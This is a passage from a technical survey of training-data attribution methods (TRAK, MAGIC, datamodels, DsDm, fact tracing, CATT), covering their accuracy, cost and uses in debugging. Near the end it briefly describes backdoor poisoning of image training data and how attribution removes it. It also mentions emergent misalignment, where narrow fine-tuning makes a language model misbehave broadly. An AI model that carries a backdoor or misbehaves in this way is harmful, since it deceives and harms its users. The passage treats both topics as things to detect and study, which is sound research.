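The Newton step adds little error, but linearization adds an error as large as the influence TRAK is estimating. TRAK therefore can't reliably give the exact size of an effect or the exact ranking of examples. It can still identify the training examples that matter most, because strong influences exceed weak ones by a factor of B and linearization preserves this gap.

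Projection narrows the gap between strong and weak scores. Halving k halves the strong scores but reduces the weak ones by only about 30%, so the two groups overlap if k is too small. Tong and colleagues show this in a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, where they divide the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after both linearization and the Newton step. After projection it was 1.42 with k at 75% of d, 1.11 at 50%, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

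Averaging over M models, each with its own random projection, helps because the theory then requires Mk, rather than k alone, to be much larger than d/B². But TRAK averages Q separately, which biases the size of the scores, and adding more models does not remove this bias.

The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples. Most deep networks have more parameters than that. ResNet-9, for example, has millions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension to larger models and report a similar pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10. In the theory a larger k only helps, but Park and colleagues had earlier found that the LDS on CIFAR-2 rose with k up to a point and then fell. They suspect that a small projection also acts as regularization, preventing the regression from fitting noise.

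### Scores from untrained networks

The derivation of TRAK starts from a fully trained network, but the method works to some extent without any training. Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed TRAK scores from networks with random parameters in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025). They used a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits, and ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2. The LDS was clearly above zero, and the scores also detected deliberately mislabeled examples better than chance. Averaging over more random networks improved the results, as it does with trained networks.

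Zhang and colleagues found something similar with the language model GPT-2 and WikiText-2, a Wikipedia dataset. TRAK scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning on this dataset had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of the text with the highest scores, it made little difference which version of the model the scores came from.

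The architecture matters more. To predict the outputs of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, they computed scores from other networks trained on the same images. Scores from a tiny network of the same family, with 1.5% of the parameters, had an LDS of 0.212, compared with 0.324 for scores from ResNet-9 itself. Scores from ResNet-18, which is more than twice as large as ResNet-9 but built differently, had an LDS of only 0.099. Training the other networks to imitate ResNet-9's outputs hardly helped.

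This is useful for choosing training data before training a model. It also suggests that TRAK largely measures how an architecture relates the examples to one another, and that little of what it measures is specific to one trained network. The LDS as Park and colleagues use it would not separate the effects of the architecture from those of a particular network, because it averages over networks with different seeds. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism and call for tests that apply to an individual trained model.

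### MAGIC: differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC for individual models trained with a fixed random seed. It computes the influence function exactly, without the Hessian or a linearized network.

Training is a long sequence of small parameter updates, each computed from a batch of examples. MAGIC uses calculus to work backward through these updates, starting with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters. At each update, it calculates how the output would have changed if each example in the batch had counted slightly more. It also computes the gradient with respect to the parameters before that update, for use at the previous update. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions from every update.

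A model with one parameter and two updates shows the arithmetic. The parameter starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway toward one number, first 2 and then 4. It goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2.5, which is the output. If the two examples have weights w₁ and w₂, the output is

$$f(w_1,w_2)=w_1+2w_2-\tfrac12 w_1w_2.$$

With both weights at 1, the derivatives are 0.5 for the first example and 1.5 for the second. The first example has less influence partly because the second update undoes half of its effect. Deleting the first example should lower the output to 2.0, and deleting the second should lower it to 1.0. Both predictions are exact. Deleting both should lower the output to 0.5, but the true output is 0, because the derivatives ignore the interaction between the two updates.

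The same thing happens with real networks. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, whereas TRAK's predictions were the wrong order of magnitude. But MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute the decline to curvature, as in the example above, and regard MAGIC as close to the best that any additive method can do for small removals.

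The comparison with TRAK is not quite like for like. Park and colleagues average five networks with different seeds for each subset, which removes much of the random variation that TRAK isn't designed to predict. The MAGIC test uses one network per subset, always with the same seed. Some of that network's response to the missing data is specific to the seed, and a method that averages over seeds will miss it. The low scores show that TRAK is bad at explaining one particular network, but they are weaker evidence about how well it predicts average behavior. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would also predict average behavior, though the computation would grow with the number of seeds.

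That computing time is already the main drawback. Each target example needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on a data-center GPU, which Ilyas and Engstrom found was faster than TRAK. But for all 10,000 test images it would take more than 100 days, while TRAK's computing time would hardly change because it can reuse its training gradients for every target.

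MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the output. Making a standard training routine smooth can take some work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimizer to keep the gradients from becoming extremely large. A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data from those steps.

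### Bergson's replication

A separate group has since reproduced the central result. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library, developed mainly at the research group EleutherAI, that includes the first public implementation of MAGIC. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, closely following one of Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, and retrained it 400 times to measure the LDS on 50 target examples.

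| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with a structured approximation of the Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients, for very large datasets | 0.184 |

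This comparison did not include TRAK, although the library does. The large gap between MAGIC and SOURCE suggests that approximating the path of training loses most of the information about how a particular model responds to its data.

Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to full differentiation that their resources allow. For many targets, they recommend EK-FAC or TrackStar, which can store the training gradients once and reuse them. The original MAGIC saves disk space by repeating parts of the training run, but their version can store more intermediate states to reduce this recomputation. Neither version can trace a model's behavior to its pretraining data if the developer has released only the final weights, as with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For those models, MAGIC works only on fine-tuning that users do themselves.

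## Uses in understanding and debugging models

Debugging a model often requires scores for thousands of target examples, which is practical with datamodels and TRAK but not with MAGIC.

### Leaked test images and hidden groups

If a test photo is nearly identical to a training photo, the network can get it right from memory, and the measured accuracy will be too high. Finding such pairs in CIFAR-10 by comparing every test image with every training image would take 500 million comparisons. Ilyas and colleagues cut this to ten per test image by looking only at the training images with the highest datamodel weights. For each test image, nine crowd workers marked any of the ten that clearly came from the same scene. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers marked the same training image.

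The crowd workers had to judge small, blurry photos, but the satellite images in FMoW come with coordinates, which allow a more objective check. Ilyas and colleagues counted a test image as leaked if a training image lay within a chosen distance of it, and as detected if that training image had one of the ten highest weights. Datamodels consistently detected more leaks than the standard approach, which looks for training images with similar internal representations in a trained network. About 20% of test images lay within a quarter of a mile of a training image, even though duplicates had already been removed from the dataset.

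The weights can also reveal groups within a dataset. Each CIFAR-10 image has a datamodel with 50,000 weights. Ilyas and colleagues treat these weights as the coordinates of a point, which they call a datamodel embedding. Two images are close together if networks rely on the same training images to classify both. Clustering the points within each class produced groups of images that share a distinctive look, without any labels for those groups.

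Ilyas and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most. The images at one end of a direction usually shared a visual feature, such as a pose or a color scheme. They then removed the training images that mattered most to a direction and retrained, to check that networks used these features. Accuracy fell on the images at one end and rose on those at the other.

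Datamodel embeddings also appear to contain more detail than a network's own internal representations. Ten directions account for 90% of the variation in the representations from a network's second-to-last layer, while 500 directions account for only half of the variation in datamodel embeddings. Noise in the estimated weights would also spread the variation over many directions, but even the 76th direction picked out images that clearly resembled each other.

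### Comparing two ways of training

Two training methods can produce networks that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for these features by comparing datamodels. It fits a datamodel for every test image under each method, using the same training set, and scales each datamodel's list of weights to length 1. For each test image, it then removes the part of the first method's weights that points in the same direction as the second's.

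Suppose there are three training images, and their weights for one test image are (0.6, 0.8, 0) under the first method and (1, 0, 0) under the second. The inner product is 0.6, so the calculation subtracts 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8, 0). The only nonzero weight is now on the second training image, which only the first method relies on. Plain subtraction would give (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which also has a nonzero weight on the first training image even though both methods rely on it.

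PCA on these remainders finds combinations of training images that affect many test images under only one method. ModelDiff returns the test images that depend most on each combination. A person then guesses what feature these images share and adds it to other images to see whether the two kinds of network respond differently.

One comparison was between networks trained with and without data augmentation, the practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images. On Living17, a task derived from ImageNet, the networks were 89% accurate with augmentation and 81% without. One group of images that ModelDiff returned showed salamanders with yellow polka dots, so Shah and colleagues overlaid faint yellow dots on test images in general. The dots raised the average probability of "salamander" by 14 percentage points in the networks trained with augmentation and by 2 points in those trained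 without it. Augmentation therefore improved accuracy but also made the networks more dependent on a superficial texture.

The experiment shows that the networks respond to dots, but not how often dots determine their answers on ordinary photos. The method also depends on a person noticing the right feature. Still, it can find differences that a comparison of predictions would miss. When Shah and colleagues looked only at test images where both kinds of network gave the same answer, they found similar features. Park and colleagues later repeated the augmentation study with TRAK scores and again found similar features, using about a hundredth of the computing time.

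### Removing harmful examples

Suppose a classifier is trained to label the person in a photo as young or old, and most of the training photos show young women or old men. The classifier may use gender as a shortcut and do badly on old women and young men. A common remedy is to discard photos from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, instead remove only the photos that seem to do harm.

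The method needs group labels for a small validation set, but not for the training set. For each training photo, it averages the TRAK scores over the validation photos in each group, which estimates the photo's effect on that group. It then averages these estimates over the groups, weighting each group by the exponential of its loss so that groups with higher loss count more. Finally, it removes every training photo whose weighted average is negative and retrains the model.

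For example, if two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1.22, so the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A training photo that scores −0.3 for the first group and 0.4 for the second has a weighted score of 0.69 × (−0.3) + 0.31 × 0.4 = −0.08, so the method removes it. With equal weights, the score would be 0.05 and the method would keep the photo.

Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA-Age, a set of face photos with 40,000 in the larger groups and 10,000 in the smaller ones. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. The method removed about 10,000 photos, while balancing the groups would remove 30,000. The best competing method that used the same group labels reached 70.4%. A reweighting method that used group labels for the whole training set also reached 75.6%.

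A version without group labels did just as well on this dataset, at 76.0%. It splits the validation photos into two groups by applying PCA to their TRAK scores. But it is not always fully automatic, because on one text dataset the researchers chose the PCA direction by inspection.

Many of the photos scored as most harmful were mislabeled. They were concentrated in odd combinations such as "young" with gray hair and "old" with bushy eyebrows. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from removing labeling errors rather than correcting the imbalance between groups.

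Attribution can also help against backdoor attacks, in which someone adds a pattern, such as a small red square, to training images that all have the same label, so that the model later gives that label to any image with the pattern. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses datamodel weights to search for groups of training images that strongly affect one another. In eight CIFAR-10 tests, removing the suspect images raised accuracy on images with the pattern from 11–76% to 83–85%.

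The goal of machine unlearning is to remove the effect of certain training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) proposes using data attribution to predict the outputs of a model retrained without that data, then fine-tuning the existing model to match those predictions.

### Selecting text for a language model

Developers can use the same scores to choose training data. They often filter web text by its similarity to sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) instead chose the text they predicted would most reduce a model's loss on target tasks.

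They started with C4, a large collection of web text, and divided it into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They chose three target tasks: reading comprehension, quiz questions and completing a passage. Using TRAK with four small models of 125 million parameters, they estimated each piece's effect on the loss for every target example. They averaged these estimates, kept the pieces with the lowest predicted loss, and trained larger models on them. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 benchmarks they report.

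| Training text | Model size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| Random, with twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 1.3 billion | 36.4% |
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Similar to good sources (classifier) | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| Similar to good sources (word patterns) | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |

Overall, a model trained on text chosen by DsDm matched a larger model trained on random text with twice the compute, while choosing text by similarity was slightly worse than choosing at random. DsDm raised accuracy from 18.8% to 25.5% on CoQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, but lowered it from 44.9% to 42.3% on HellaSwag, which tests language understanding and on which the larger model scored 50.1%. The saving in compute therefore depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble the target tasks.

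The highest-ranked text often looked useless. For the reading comprehension task, it included a sofa advertisement and a repetitive dictionary entry, while some of the lowest-ranked pieces contained ordinary questions and answers. But a model that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the lowest-ranked pieces did worse than one trained on randomly chosen text. This is good evidence that the scores measured an effect on training that a human reader would have missed.

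### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Fact tracing means finding the training documents from which a language model learned a given fact. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark for it called FTRACE-TREX, which consists of short texts, each labeled with the facts it contains, and questions about those facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on the texts and keep only the questions that it answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterward. For each question, an attribution method then has to rank the texts that contain the relevant fact above the rest. Its score is one divided by the rank of the first correct text, averaged over the questions, so a method whose first correct text always came second would score 0.5.

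Park and colleagues ran this test on mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a keyword search formula that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

Fine-tuning the model again without the texts that TRAK ranked highest reduced its accuracy on the questions by 34%, while removing BM25's top-ranked texts reduced it by only 10%. Removing the texts labeled as stating the facts reduced accuracy by just 12%, so the model could learn most of the answers some other way.

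The model may combine facts. It could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt, though the benchmark counts neither text as correct. The model may also learn from a sentence's form. A text explaining that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it identify a person from Korea as Korean. Some labels may also be wrong, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large gap.

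*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* found that the training pairs that most resemble a target can differ from those that most influence how CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, handles it. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs that most resembled the target lowered it by 0.11.

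A reader who wants to check a model's answer needs a document that states it, while a developer who wants the model to stop giving that answer needs to find the training documents that caused it, which may not mention the fact.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) focuses on finding documents that support an answer and treats causal attribution as a separate question. Its results show that resemblance is an unreliable guide even to which documents state a fact. Li and colleagues trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and on altered copies. Some copies kept the topic and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answers. Averaged over plainly worded and disguised questions, the best of eleven text-search methods placed a supporting document in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained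 partly on the misleading copies did so 52.2% of the time.

### The CATT benchmark and log-odds gradients

In real training data, many documents may state the same fact, and others may look relevant but not be. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, vary these conditions one at a time in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). In one of its two tasks, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented functions that each return a constant value. The model could not have known these functions beforehand, so it must have learned each value from the documents about that function. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that an attribution method ranks in its top N.

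With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 when each function had one document to below 0.1 when each had 50. The recall of EK-FAC, a type of influence function, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents written in the same format as the test question but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero regardless of how many documents taught each function. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name to search for.

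An attribution method can have low recall without being wrong about causes. A distractor may help the model answer by teaching it the format of the question, but ranking that distractor highly is scored as an error. When 50 documents teach the same fact, the true effect of each may be too small to distinguish from noise.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score a document. Only a few of its tokens contain the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them. The standard training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token, then

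$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor 1 − p almost eliminates the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. After fine-tuning, the model might give the function's value a probability of 0.99 and a filler word a probability of 0.5. The factors are then 0.01 and 0.5, so the filler word contributes 50 times as much, other things being equal.

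The proposed fix is to use the gradient of the log odds, which lacks this factor. For TRAK, this means dropping Q, the term that shrinks the scores of examples the model already predicts well. A document that taught the model a fact is often one of these examples.

A second change is to average only the highest token scores in each document. Yu and colleagues tried both changes on a simple method that takes the inner product of two gradients, using 50 documents per function and distractors. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 when averaging only the top ten token scores, 0.35 with log odds and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the CATT datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

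They also returned to FTRACE-TREX and repeated the retraining test. The table shows how much accuracy fell after they removed the largest number of top-ranked texts. TRAK used only the log-odds change, while the other methods used both.

| Method | Original drop | Drop after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Gradient inner product | 7% | 23% |

The improvement for TRAK is probably smaller than it looks. Park and colleagues reported a 34% drop with the original TRAK on the same benchmark, compared with 8% here. The two experiments may differ in ways that matter, but 40% is only a modest improvement on the earlier result. The gains for the other two methods are better evidence that the log-odds change helps. Choosing only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six percentage points in either direction, a much smaller effect than on CATT.

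Yu and colleagues mention a possible application to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly. They did not test this application, and their CATT experiments cover only one-token answers. Misbehavior often appears in long responses, and the training data that caused it may look nothing like those responses, so keyword search would probably not help much in finding that data.
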